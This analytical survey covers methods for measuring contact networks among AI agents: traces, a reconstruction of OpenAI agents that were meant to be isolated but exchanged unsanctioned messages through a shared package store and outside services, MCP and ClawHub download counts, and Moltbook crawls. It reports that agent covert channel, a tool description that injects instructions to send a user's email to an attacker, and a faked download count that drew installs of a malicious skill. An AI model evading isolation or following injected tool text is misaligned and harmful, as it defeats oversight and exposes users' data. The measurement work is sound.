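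The conventions also keep changing. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and according to Wang they still had no official release there in late August. Earlier, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP and version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. OpenTelemetry tells libraries built for version 1.36 or earlier not to change their default output, so two agents in the same company may record the same action differently. An analyst who searches only for the current span names could give an agent that uses an older library a degree of zero.

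### How companies build their agents

Whether a company has usable traces depends on how it built its agents. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Most of these systems were simple. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agents followed a structured workflow, and 68% of the deployed agents in the survey took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Simple systems are easier to measure because their designers have already decided most of the contacts. The company can compare the links in its traces with the design and investigate any link that appears in only one of them.

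However, in 17 of the 20 case studies, the team had written its own agent software instead of using a framework such as LangChain. Many frameworks can produce spans with little extra work, but custom software produces only the spans that its developers add. *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal from Kubernetes, the open-source project for managing containers, would have gateways and similar intermediaries produce traces. That would help with custom agents, but only for traffic that crosses the network.

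About 92.5% of the deployed agents in the survey served people, so direct requests from other software seem to have been uncommon. However, 69% retrieved confidential data, so many of them probably read from internal stores. For these agents, the document index may be a better source of data on contacts than the traces.

The percentages describe the respondents, who were not a random sample of organisations. Pan and colleagues started their interviews with teams in their own professional network and expanded from there, and they advertised the survey at conferences, in online courses and on social media. Some companies' policies prevented their teams from taking part, and the case studies were mostly from the Americas. Every survey question was optional, and only 60 people answered the one about steps. Even if those 60 were a random sample, a result of 68% would be compatible with a true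 share between about 56% and 79%. The data are also a year old. SoluTerminal found that messages from agents started most of its paid work in one week of November 2026, which suggests that some companies now look very different.

### A reconstruction from two kinds of record

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through a shared package store. The investigation that followed, by researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the best documented attempt to work out which agents in a large group wrote and read which messages. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked mainly from a copy of the part of the store that served as the main message board and transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

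The copy contained about 1.2 million entries in the agents' message format. Around 87% were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. The investigators had to reassemble these to arrive at the figure of over 70,000 messages and files. Counting every entry as a message would have overstated the traffic about seventeenfold, mostly for agents that shared files. Wijk and colleagues also checked with an OpenAI researcher that the other 18.8 million entries did not look like intentional communication. Some of those entries could still count as contacts under a broader definition that includes unintentional ones.

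The board itself was good evidence of what agents wrote, but not of what they read. A strict rule for identifying messages directed at a particular agent matched just under 25,000 of roughly 63,000 non-file messages. The rule probably missed many others, and anyone on the board could read even a directed message. Linking all 1,200 participants because they used the same board would produce about 720,000 links and a κ of 1,198, but these figures would not show who read what.

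The transcripts could narrow this down. Wijk and colleagues had a language model pick out, from each chunk of a transcript, the five most important messages that the agent wrote and the ten most important that it read. They matched reads to writes using identifiers in the messages, which produced a database of about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, far more than the board contained. Some were duplicates, but the researchers think a larger number were messages that agents tried and failed to post. A sender's log can include failed attempts, so it is worth checking it against the store, which has only the messages that arrived.

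This database was meant for reconstructing events, and two choices in its design affect any degrees calculated from it. The limit of ten reads per chunk would understate the in-degree of agents that read a lot. A message also counted as read only if the agent did something non-trivial with it, which leaves out text that reached an agent without visible effect. The count of contacts therefore already includes part of the chance of transmission, T.

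The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not feasibly reconstruct those in the time available. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between from the number of steps. To test the method, they hid known times and predicted them from the neighbouring ones. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst error was about nine hours. The known times tend to cluster, so the tests are weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without any.

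These errors are small enough for a timeline but too large for matching reads to writes by time alone. The board received an average of about nine messages and files a minute, so an error of one minute leaves many possible matches. Matching by content is much safer, because if an agent's input contains a distinctive message, the read must have come after the write, even if the estimated times suggest otherwise.

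### How much the transcripts covered

To measure coverage, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random non-file messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and only the likely writer for six more. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. Many transcripts ended early or had gaps where an agent's environment had restarted.

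With 93 successes in 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97%. Sampling bias matters more for a contact graph, because messages drawn at random are more likely to come from agents that wrote many. Suppose the dataset lacked 100 agents that had each posted once. Their messages would make up about 0.16% of the total, and a sample of 100 would have only a 15% chance of including any of them. The check also can't detect a missing agent that read the board but never wrote. The chart of agents' activity by Wijk and colleagues has a separate colour for agents that had read from the board but not yet written to it, so such readers existed for at least part of the time.

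OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package store, but the investigators found that some agents also exchanged files through outside services. The researchers discovered another channel only while searching the transcripts for something else. A complete record of a known channel can therefore miss contacts made through other channels.

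Wijk and colleagues estimate that the analysis also used about $400,000 worth of model credits, and they warn that the models made errors that the researchers took some time to notice. Recording the time, writer and message identifier when an action happens would cost far less than recovering them afterwards.

### Select agents by exposure, not by outcome

For their first two visits, the investigators had an incomplete dataset of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for indicators of intrusion. In an early check, they identified 15 relevant messages and found the writers of only three in this set. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the check with around 300 relevant messages and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. The difference between three and six shows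 how much a coverage estimate can depend on how thorough the search is. Fifteen messages were also far too few for a precise estimate, since three matches in 15 are compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 48%.

For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple text search for the board's location. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the combined total to about 1,300. Unlike the first rule, which selected agents for what they did, the search selected them for using the channel.

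This difference affects almost every quantity of interest. The original 285 transcripts were about 22% of the final total but contained roughly 30% of the activity, so their agents were about one and a half times as active as the rest, and their average would probably have been too high. The error in T would be larger. If 1,000 agents read a bad note and 200 act on it, T is 20%, but a sample selected for having acted on the note gives 100%.

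Nothing in the first set showed that most of the activity was missing. Wijk and colleagues could estimate how much was missing because they could check the transcripts against the board, which was a separate record. Researchers can also use two overlapping records to estimate how much activity is missing from both, a method known as capture–recapture.

The second rule works only for a channel that somebody already knows about, and it leaves out agents that never used the channel. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the mean degree over all of them would be far lower than the mean over the 1,200 participants. κ would be the same, because an agent with no contacts adds nothing to the sum of k(k−1) or the sum of k, and the number of agents cancels when ⟨k(k−1)⟩ is divided by ⟨k⟩.

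### A wiki that kept the writes

Sometimes the shared store is the only source. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on a public German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers believe these agents were a different group from the one Wijk and colleagues studied. They recovered the posts from the wiki's edit history, including many from pages the site's owner had deleted. Separating agents from people was relatively easy because the wiki had otherwise received only 20 edits in the last decade.

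An edit history records the page, the text, the time and the name the writer used. An analyst can use these to build a graph of agents and pages, and to work out whose text was on a page at any moment. Agents choose the names they enter, so one agent may appear under several names, and several agents may share a name.

The edit history doesn't record reads, but researchers can infer some of them from replies. For example, one agent posted a tip, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked, so the second agent had almost certainly read the tip. An agent that read and used the same tip without replying would leave no edit. Some replies are also missing from the history, because the main wiki saved only edits of more than 64 characters and a related one only those of more than 100. Brief acknowledgements are the most likely to be missing.

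The site publicly logs visitors' IP addresses, and collusion.wiki used these to date visits from addresses related to OpenAI. But many agents can share an address and one agent can use several, so an address doesn't reliably identify an agent. The researchers had none of the agents' transcripts. OpenAI could search any transcripts it still holds for the text of the 18,000 posts, which would recover many of the missing reads.

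## Read tool registries and download counts

Model providers and companies rarely share their records of agents' activity, but registries are public, and many publish a download count for each entry. These counts are the easiest data to get for identifying resources that could be hubs. However, a server's download count can be far above or far below the number of agents that use it.

### From a listing to a contact

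For a listed server to put two agents in contact, someone must first install it, or connect to it if its publisher runs it remotely. An agent must then call one of the server's tools, and the tool must return text that another agent left. Download counts cover installs but not remote connections or the later steps.

Suppose three companies use the same server for a month. The first has no agents, but its automated tests install the server from scratch 200 times a day. The second runs 500 agents that install it from the company's own mirror, which downloaded one copy from the registry. The third runs 500 agents that connect to the publisher's remote version. The registry counts 6,000 downloads for the first company, one for the second and none for the third. Only the third company's agents share a running server that could pass text between them.

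| Step | Makes the download count too high | Makes it too low |
|---|---|---|
| Listing to installation | Automated builds, mirrors, security scanners | Caches, private mirrors, installation from source code, remote servers |
| Installation to running agent | Repeat installs by one agent | One installation that many agents use |
| Running agent to tool call | Servers that agents never call | Many calls after one installation |
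| Tool call to contact | Tools that return no other agent's text | One call that returns text from many agents |

Real counts can be just as misleading. In June 2023 a script downloaded 4,814 Python packages about 100 times each, adding roughly 480,000 downloads to the public record without adding any users. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) describes the script as part of an experiment on whether popularity attracts more users. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, logs the software behind each download so that analysts can remove known bots, but this script's downloads passed as human. The researchers had to stop the script from using its local cache, because installers normally reuse files they already have, and PyPI doesn't count that reuse as a download.

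Ordinary automation also inflates download counts. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* (2023) describes server scripts that accidentally download a package hundreds or thousands of times, and a background level of downloads even for packages that nobody supports any more. Mirrors and bots download every package on PyPI and npm, the main registry for JavaScript, according to *SpellBound* (2020). *Download pumping*, by the security company Tenable, explains that a publisher can attract more of this traffic just by releasing many versions.

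Agents can also install the same server repeatedly. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports that a common command for launching servers from npm retrieves the latest version each time it runs. A coding agent that starts every session on a new virtual machine has no cache to reuse, so its downloads are closer to a count of sessions than of agents. A download count can therefore be higher or lower than the number of agents that use a server.

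An installed server can affect an agent that never calls it, because the agent's software sends the model a description of every available tool. Li and Gao put an instruction about email in the description of a tool for adding numbers. In most of their tests, the model sent the user's email to the attacker's address without calling the adding tool. Installations therefore matter more than calls if the concern is a server turning malicious, but text from another agent normally arrives only through a call.

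Whether a call can bring in such text depends on what the server connects to. Copies of a server on separate machines often connect to the same online service. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) cites a study of 116 official servers in which 89% relied at least partly on an existing web service's interface. Two agents with separate copies of an issue tracker's server can read each other's comments in the tracker, so the hub is the tracker rather than the server.

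Several packages may also connect to the same service. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server", and in 80.6% of these groups the packages had different maintainers. When these packages connect to the same product, counting downloads by package splits one hub into several smaller ones.

### The study of 177,436 tools

The UK AI Security Institute has made the most extensive use of download counts to study agents. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 73,338 candidate MCP servers, published between November 2024 and February 2026, from GitHub, the registry Smithery and two popular lists of servers. Stein removed duplicates, entries without any stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and entries that did not describe their tools clearly, and used a language model to discard documentation and unrelated code.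 This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

Only 3,854 of these servers, about 20%, had download data on npm or PyPI. People may have used the rest by connecting to them remotely or installing them from source code. The servers with data had 78 million downloads. Official servers, which registered companies publish, received 45 million of these, or 58%, although they provided less than 5% of the tools in the dataset.

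Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads. Stein also sorted tools by whether they read information, analyse it or act on something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. This trend matters for the contact graph because an agent has to write something before another can read it.

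However, the registries count downloads of whole servers, and Stein assumed that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading files, which everyone uses, and nine for changing them, which nobody uses, this method classifies 90% of its use as action. The rise to 65% is therefore better evidence of what agents could do than of what they did.

Stein warns that the download data may mostly show which tools developers try out, and checked them against Smithery's own use counts for January to August 2025, which include remote servers, unlike the download data. IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery, and Stein concludes that the sample is slightly biased towards developers. The bias looks larger for all other kinds of work, which had 20% of uses but only 10% of downloads. The paper's appendix also gives lower Smithery figures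 for IT tools, 65% and 75%, which would widen the gap. Smithery's users aren't a random sample of people who run agents either, so neither source gives the true share of IT tools.

Downloads were concentrated in a few servers. On npm, the top 1% of servers (13 servers) received 79.3% of downloads. On PyPI, 13 servers received 42.9%. Automated builds could explain some of this concentration, since one widely used product that installs a server in every test run might produce millions of downloads. Bots that download every package can't explain it, because they add about as many downloads to an obscure package as to a popular one.

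About half of the PyPI downloads with location data came from the United States. Stein derived the locations from the requesting IP addresses, so a French company's automated build on a rented server in Virginia would count as American. The figure is therefore a poor guide to where the people running the agents are.

### Why registry censuses disagree

Researchers' counts of MCP servers vary widely. Li and Gao collected 67,057 from six registries in June and July 2025. A few weeks later, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, started crawling six lists, several of them the same, and found 8,401 valid projects. In August 2026, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry. These figures count different things, so they don't show a collapse followed by a recovery.

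| Census | Date | Where | Main filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | Mid-2025 | Six registries | Must use an MCP developer kit (npm only) | 67,057 servers |
| Guo and colleagues | July–September 2025 | Six lists | No duplicates, placeholders or abandoned projects | 8,060 servers, 341 clients |
| Stein | To February 2026 | GitHub, Smithery, two lists | At least one star, described tools | 19,388 servers |
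| Chidambaram and colleagues | June 2026 | GitHub search | Signs of activity or interest | 33,319 repositories |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | Official registry | None | 21,643 servers |

Duplicates probably explain most of the difference between the two 2025 counts. Li and Gao appear to have added up the entries in each registry, and they note that some entries link to the same code. The six lists that Guo and colleagues crawled had 47,426 server entries in total. Merging duplicates reduced these to 16,950, and removing placeholders, inactive copies and abandoned projects left 8,060. If the same two steps removed the same proportions from Li and Gao's total, about 11,400 servers would remain.

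The overlap between lists is less certain than these totals suggest. Guo and colleagues put the share of projects on more than one list at 41.9% in one place and 32.3% in another. Neither figure is high enough to explain how so many entries merged into so few servers, unless individual lists also contain duplicates.

Small changes to a filter can greatly change how many repositories are counted. Chidambaram and colleagues searched GitHub for 24 terms related to MCP, which returned 325,580 results from 148,919 repositories. Removing empty and inactive ones left 131,727. They then kept any repository with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits, which left 33,319. Requiring all three would have left only 3,703. Not all of the 33,319 are tool servers, because the search also found programs that only connect to them.

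In a study of hubs, which entries a filter removes matters more than how many. Dropping projects without stars probably loses few heavily used public servers. By contrast, *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a security study of 6,309 skills (reusable instructions for agents), deliberately left out the most popular ones because they already receive scrutiny. This is reasonable for finding overlooked security problems, but it removes the hubs from the sample.

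Any count also needs a date. *Beyond Maliciousness* cites crawls that found 15,082 skills on one marketplace in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. Listings have also become easy to produce. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, so the number of servers can grow quickly without matching growth in users.

Kraishan's census avoids some of these problems by taking every entry in one registry, but the registry has little information about what each server does. It had one record for each published version, 72,606 in total for 21,643 servers, and none contained tool definitions. An analyst can't tell from a record whether the server stores text from one agent and returns it to another. Kraishan looked for tool definitions in the source code instead, and recovered them from 4,238 of 13,051 repositories.

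The records are more useful for separating local servers from remote ones. About 73% listed a package to install and 36% listed a remote address, so at least 9% listed both. Agents in different organisations could share a running server that has a remote address, but the registry doesn't record whether any do.

A server's name is also an unreliable identifier over time. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name. An analyst who treats such a server as one node may link agents that used it before the move to agents that used it afterwards, even if the two hosts share no data.

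### The counter that anyone could raise

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the registry listed 65,175 skills with 62.3 million downloads on 22 June. The median skill had 515 downloads, and the top 1% of skills received 21% of all downloads, compared with 79% for the top 1% of MCP servers on npm.

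Some of this difference may come from automated traffic. If bots downloaded each skill 250 times, removing those downloads would raise the top 1%'s share from 21% to about 29%. Such downloads therefore make a registry look less dominated by hubs than it is, although they barely affect the ranking of the most popular entries.

Deliberate manipulation has affected the ranking on ClawHub. The security company Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how its researchers made their own skill the most downloaded in its category. ClawHub limited requests from each user or address and ignored repeat downloads of the same skill within an hour. But its developers had accidentally left a second function open to the public, which raised the counter without these checks.

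The researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. It contained hidden but harmless code that sent them the username and domain name of each machine that ran it. They then sent more than 20,000 fake download requests, which took the skill to the top of its category within minutes. Over six days they recorded about 3,900 executions in more than 50 cities, including some at several public companies. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and ClawHub's developers fixed it within 24 hours.

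The same registry had a similar flaw earlier. The Stack reported that Jamieson O'Reilly raised another skill's download count to over 4,000 when the registry had no check for repeat downloads.

The 3,900 executions came from at most 3,900 agents, and probably fewer, since one agent can run a skill many times. All the agents sent data to the same server, but Silverfort doesn't describe sending anything back. By Silverfort's account, then, the skill was a hub in the graph of agents and resources but passed no text between agents. An attacker could have used the same connection to send instructions to every machine.

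### When a count is also a cause

ClawHub's download count was both a measurement of popularity and a cause of it, because the registry used the count to rank search results. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) models the ranking with the score

S = text relevance + 0.08 log(1 + downloads)

where text relevance combines matching words with similarity of meaning. If the logarithm is natural, going from no downloads to 579, the average in the paper's sample of skills, adds 0.51 to the score. Going from there to 20,000 adds only another 0.28. The first few hundred downloads therefore matter most, and they are also the cheapest to fake.

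Agents that search the registry receive this score too. When Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendars, the agent picked the malicious one, explaining that this skill had the highest score. If agents often choose this way, a skill with an early lead will keep gaining installations, because each one raises its count. The skill would then be a real hub, though its large count may reflect early luck or fraud rather than usefulness.

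It is unclear how strong this effect is. Silverfort had no comparison skill with an uninflated count, so an unknown number of the 3,900 executions would have happened anyway. The agent's choice is a single reported example. Shen and Sood found no detectable effect in two randomised experiments. In one, 100 of 622 new Python packages received extra stars on GitHub, and their downloads grew no faster than those of the others. In the other, they compared 4,814 packages that their script had downloaded with 19,102 that it hadn't. When the script stopped, the median treated package was 83 downloads ahead of the comparison group, and its lead didn't grow afterwards.

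These results apply only partly to agents. The treatments were small, and Shen and Sood could rule out only large effects on average downloads. They also argue that developers have good reason to examine a package before relying on it, whereas agents often install software with little human oversight. ClawHub's count affected which skills appeared first in a search, so it could influence people and agents that never looked at it. Shen and Sood suggest giving coding agents a choice of packages with randomly varied counts, which would measure the effect directly without manipulating a live registry.

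Until someone runs that experiment, saving counts daily is more useful than reading them once. An attack like Silverfort's would appear as a sudden jump, and the analyst could then see whether installations grew before or after it. Saved copies also keep the data available if the source disappears. Xiong and Zhang lost access to two of their sources during their study, including the public archive of ClawHub's skill files.

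### What the counts are good for

Download counts can support a rough ranking of servers. If downloads per agent vary by up to a factor of ten between servers, the order of two servers is reliable only when their counts differ by more than a factor of ten. A server with a million downloads is almost certainly used by more agents than a similar one with 5,000, but not necessarily by more than one with 300,000.

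Download counts are also reasonable evidence of large trends. Monthly downloads in Stein's data rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, a 175-fold increase. Changes in how people install servers are unlikely to explain all of that, but they could easily explain a doubling, for example if coding agents moved from laptops to a new virtual machine for each session. The counts could also fall while use grows, because remote servers need no download and, as Stein notes, agents may start to build their own tools as needed.

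Tool registries and download counts are probably most useful for listing candidate hubs. An analyst could start with the 13 servers that dominate npm and check whether each one, or the service behind it, lets one agent write text that another can read. Tool gateways and model providers could then report how many agents use each server that does.

This approach works less well for general-purpose tools, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for controlling a web browser. Such tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's data. Agents can use them to contact each other through any website, so the hub might be a public wiki that isn't listed in any tool registry.

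Registry data can't show which agents share a server, and even perfectly accurate download totals would be compatible with many different contact graphs.

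## Collect contacts from public agent platforms

Public agent platforms provide named pairs of agents, which registries lack. Most of the research concerns Moltbook, a social platform for agents that works like Reddit. Accounts post on topic boards and comment on each other's posts, while people may only watch. Several research groups crawled Moltbook in its first weeks, so comparing their results shows how much their choices changed the graph.

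### From comments to links

A crawler requests the list of posts from the platform's API, then the comments under each post. Each comment includes its author, time, and an identifier for the post or comment it replies to. The analyst usually draws an arrow from the comment's author to the author it replies to, merges repeated arrows between the same two accounts, and drops arrows from an account to itself.

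Holtz graphed the platform's first 3.5 days from 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments, collected on 31 January through a dedicated account that never posted. The graph has 70,145 arrows. Reciprocity, the share of arrows whose reverse also exists, was 0.197. Assortativity, the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link, was −0.210, so busy accounts tended to have contact with quiet ones. This violates the assumption behind κ that links are random apart from the degrees.

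About 97% of the posts came from the last day and a half of the window, because Moltbook had fewer than 500 posts before 30 January.

The API also returned at most 1,000 comments per post. Only a few posts had more, but their authors are likely to be hubs, so the cap could shorten the tail of the in-degree distribution while barely affecting the median. Profiles gave the number of followers but not who they were, so they can't be used to map who follows whom. Accounts that had never posted or commented were missing.

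### Six graphs of one platform

Five later studies cover longer periods. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) is based on its own crawl of every post available on 2 February. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset that runs to 4 February and builds its graph from posts in English. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analyses nine days of data from an archive that other researchers built by monitoring the platform. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) covers two weeks but only a fraction of the comments. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 days. Where a study gives no mean in-degree, the table gives links divided by accounts.

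| Study | Window | Accounts | Directed links | A comment links to | Coverage | Degrees | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 5,981 | 70,145 | Author of the post or comment it answers | Up to 1,000 comments per post | Mean in 11.7; median in 6, out 1 | 19.7% |
| Hou and Ji | To 2 February | 17,417 | 161,320 | Same | All posts the API returned | Mean in 9.3; top 10% receive nearly half of incoming contact | Low |
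| Li and colleagues | To 4 February | 22,021 | 209,504 | Same | English posts with a named author | Mean in 9.5; in and out combined: median 5, maximum 16,879 | 12.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 27,269 | 148,273 | Same | 345,580 comments | Mean in 5.4; median out 0 | 4.1% |
| *The Moltbook Illusion* | 27 January–10 February | 22,620 | 68,207 | Author of the post, always | 11.6% of comments | Mean in 3.0 | 1.1% |
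| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 120,852 | 1,151,825 | Account it interacts with | 6.7 million comments, deep threads incomplete | Mean in 9.5 | 3.3% |

The studies agree that a few accounts have a very large share of the contact and that most contact goes one way. The three studies that report assortativity all found it negative. Most comments reply directly to a post, and few start a conversation.

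The mean in-degree is between 9 and 12 in four of the six graphs, even though their windows range from 3.5 to 40 days. In the Belgian phone records, by contrast, customers kept gaining contacts for months. Account turnover probably explains the difference. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of accounts with at least five actions had become inactive by the end of the study's window, so a longer window mostly added new accounts. Their total includes accounts without links, so the mean among connected accounts would be somewhat higher than 9.5.

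Reciprocity varies much more, from 1.1% to 19.7%. The studies that report it all seem to calculate it the same way, but they don't all define a link the same way. Suppose A writes a post, B comments on it, and A answers B. Under the usual rule, this creates a link from B to A and another from A to B, so the contact is fully reciprocal. *The Moltbook Illusion* links every commenter to the author of the post, so A's answer becomes a link from A to itself. Only the link from B to A remains, and reciprocity is zero.

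This rule therefore removes a common way for two accounts to answer each other. That makes the 1.1% figure hard to compare with the others, and the paper's claim that reciprocity is 23 times lower than in human networks is probably too strong. The rule should affect the number of links much less, since roughly nine in ten comments answer a post directly.

A burst of spam on the platform could also account for much of the fall from 12.9% to 4.1%. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that four accounts produced about a third of the comments in its main dataset, nearly all of them on 5 February. Accounts that comment on thousands of posts add thousands of one-way links. Li and colleagues' data end on 4 February, while Zhang and colleagues' data include 5 February.

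### Check whether the crawl caught the hubs

Gaps in the crawls matter at least as much as the definitions. The largest degree in Li and colleagues' graph, 16,879, probably belongs to FinallyOffline or Editor-in-Chief, two accounts they single out for commenting extremely widely. Neither is among the ten most active accounts that Zhang and colleagues list, although their collection period includes the same days and the tenth account made only 7,353 posts and comments. Zhang and colleagues' archive apparently missed most of the largest hub's activity.

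In Li and colleagues' graph, one account has a degree of 16,879 if arrows in both directions count as links. That account alone makes κ at least 680, however the other 22,020 accounts are connected. A crawl that missed it could yield a far lower κ without any sign that something was wrong.

Crawls that seem complete can also have large gaps. Li describes the 226,938 posts in *The Moltbook Illusion* as exhaustive up to 10 February. But *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of posts on Moltbook at about 717,541 when its own crawl ended, around 8 February, and that crawl retrieved 370,737 of them. Deleted posts and spam may explain some of the difference. *The Moltbook Illusion* has 46,074 comments from an account called EnronEnjoyer and 6,705 from FiverrClawOfficial, while Zhang and colleagues have 26,018 and 8,153, so each dataset apparently contains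 comments that the other lacks.

An analyst can find such gaps on Moltbook by comparing the number of comments retrieved for each post with the total in the post's record. For the most-commented post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the crawler retrieved 25,786 of the 99,463 comments Moltbook listed, or 26%. Checking the posts of the best-connected accounts first would show whether the tail of the distribution is reliable. It wouldn't reveal gaps for prolific commenters, whose activity is scattered over many posts.

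### Reading leaves no public trace

All of these graphs record only what agents write. When an agent reads a post without replying, it has received another agent's text, but the public record doesn't contain the contact.

Agents probably read posts without replying very often. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook instructed agents running OpenClaw to return every 30 minutes, check the feed, and perhaps comment or post. *The Moltbook Illusion* gives the interval as four hours or more. If an agent checks the feed every 30 minutes, sees 25 new posts each time, and comments on five posts a day, it reads up to 1,200 posts a day, but its out-degree in that day's reply graph is at most 5. Only the platform's request logs could show which accounts fetched which posts.

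Replies can also suggest contact where there was none. A reply is normally good evidence that the replier had the other account's text, but a script can reply with only the post's identifier. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of comments were exact copies of templates, and one text appeared 10,637 times. The median wait for a first comment in their data was 16 seconds, but an agent could read and answer a post in that time, so speed alone doesn't show that the post went unread. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that comments shared at most about 3% of their vocabulary with the post above them, although a short comment will always have little overlap with a long post.

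The largest hub on Moltbook may be a file called heartbeat.md. The instructions also told agents to fetch this file from the platform at each visit and follow it. Anyone able to edit it could have reached most of the active agents within hours, but none of the six graphs includes it as a node. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to Moltbook's instruction files. New hard limits changed agents' behaviour immediately, while general advice had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. The number of daily posts halved after a redesign of heartbeat.md in early March.

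Because nobody outside the platform can observe reads, claims about how things spread on Moltbook need careful checking. *Behind the Prompt* reports reproduction numbers of 1.26 to 3.53 for mentions of capabilities, such as trading or prompt injection. The researchers calculated these as

R₀ = 1 / (1 − f)

where f is the share of accounts that mentioned a category of capability, among accounts that mentioned any capability. For capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses, f was 71.7%, which gives 3.53. The formula uses no information about who had contact with whom. As the researchers acknowledge, it also gives a number above 1 as soon as anybody mentions the category. Dividing by all accounts lowers the range to between 1.09 and 1.39. When the researchers shuffled the times of the mentions, two of the three categories showed more clustering in the real data than chance would produce,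 but the risky capabilities did not.

### Find out who is behind an account

Wiz found an average of 88 registered agents per human owner on Moltbook. This average is a poor guide to the typical owner, because nothing stopped one person from registering thousands of accounts with a script. It is also a poor guide to the accounts in the graphs, because most of the graphs cover only a percent or two of registered accounts, and active accounts may have a very different ratio of agents to owners.

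All six graphs use accounts as nodes. Merging accounts by owner would be useful and looks feasible, because the dataset behind *Behind the Prompt* has owner information for every profile. Owners claimed their agents through accounts on X (formerly Twitter), so a person with several X accounts would still count as several owners.

Without owner data, researchers have looked for signs that accounts belong together. Zhang and colleagues found at least one such sign for 3,734 of 27,270 accounts, or 13.7%. They used four:

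- identical posts or comments under different names
- activity in mostly the same ten-minute periods, which they found for 160 pairs of accounts
- names that differ only by a number, such as the 141 variants of "coalition_node_"
- replies to the account's own posts

The last of these is weak evidence, because replying to yourself doesn't require a second account. It applied to 1,183 accounts, and if none of them showed another sign, leaving it out would reduce the share to 9.4%. Identical text can mislead too. The largest operation the researchers identified consisted of 2,411 posts, under 136 names, of a command to create a cryptocurrency token. The command has a fixed format, so unrelated people who wanted the token would have posted the same text. But a careful operator would show none of the four signs, so 13.7% is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

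Li argues that the four accounts behind the burst of 5 February had a single operator, because when they commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. But independent scripts that all watch for new posts would also comment within seconds of each other. Li also found that the four accounts' comments were more varied than usual, which counts against a single operator. Whether the accounts shared an operator determines whether the graph has one hub here or four.

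### Human, agent or script

*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to tell from the timing of posts whether an agent acted by itself or a person told it what to post. It uses the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the intervals between an account's posts. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, so Li classed accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and accounts above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%). The test covered only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, about 18% of all authors.

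However, an agent that wakes on schedule doesn't have to post every time. If it posts with probability p at each check, independently of the last, the coefficient is √(1 − p). The agent would have to post at more than 75% of its checks to count as autonomous. An agent that posts at 10% of them would score 0.95 without any human involvement. Moltbook was also offline for about 44 hours in early February. Unless the analyst removes that gap, it can raise even a perfectly regular agent's coefficient above 1.

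Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing, in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end. They took it as a sign of automated scripts because a quarter of the intervals were shorter than a second, whereas the other study took irregular timing as evidence of people. *Behind the Prompt* argues that no test can show whether a person directed a single post, because an operator could have privately instructed an agent to write exactly that. The main exception is a very fast reaction to unexpected news, since a person may not have had time to intervene.

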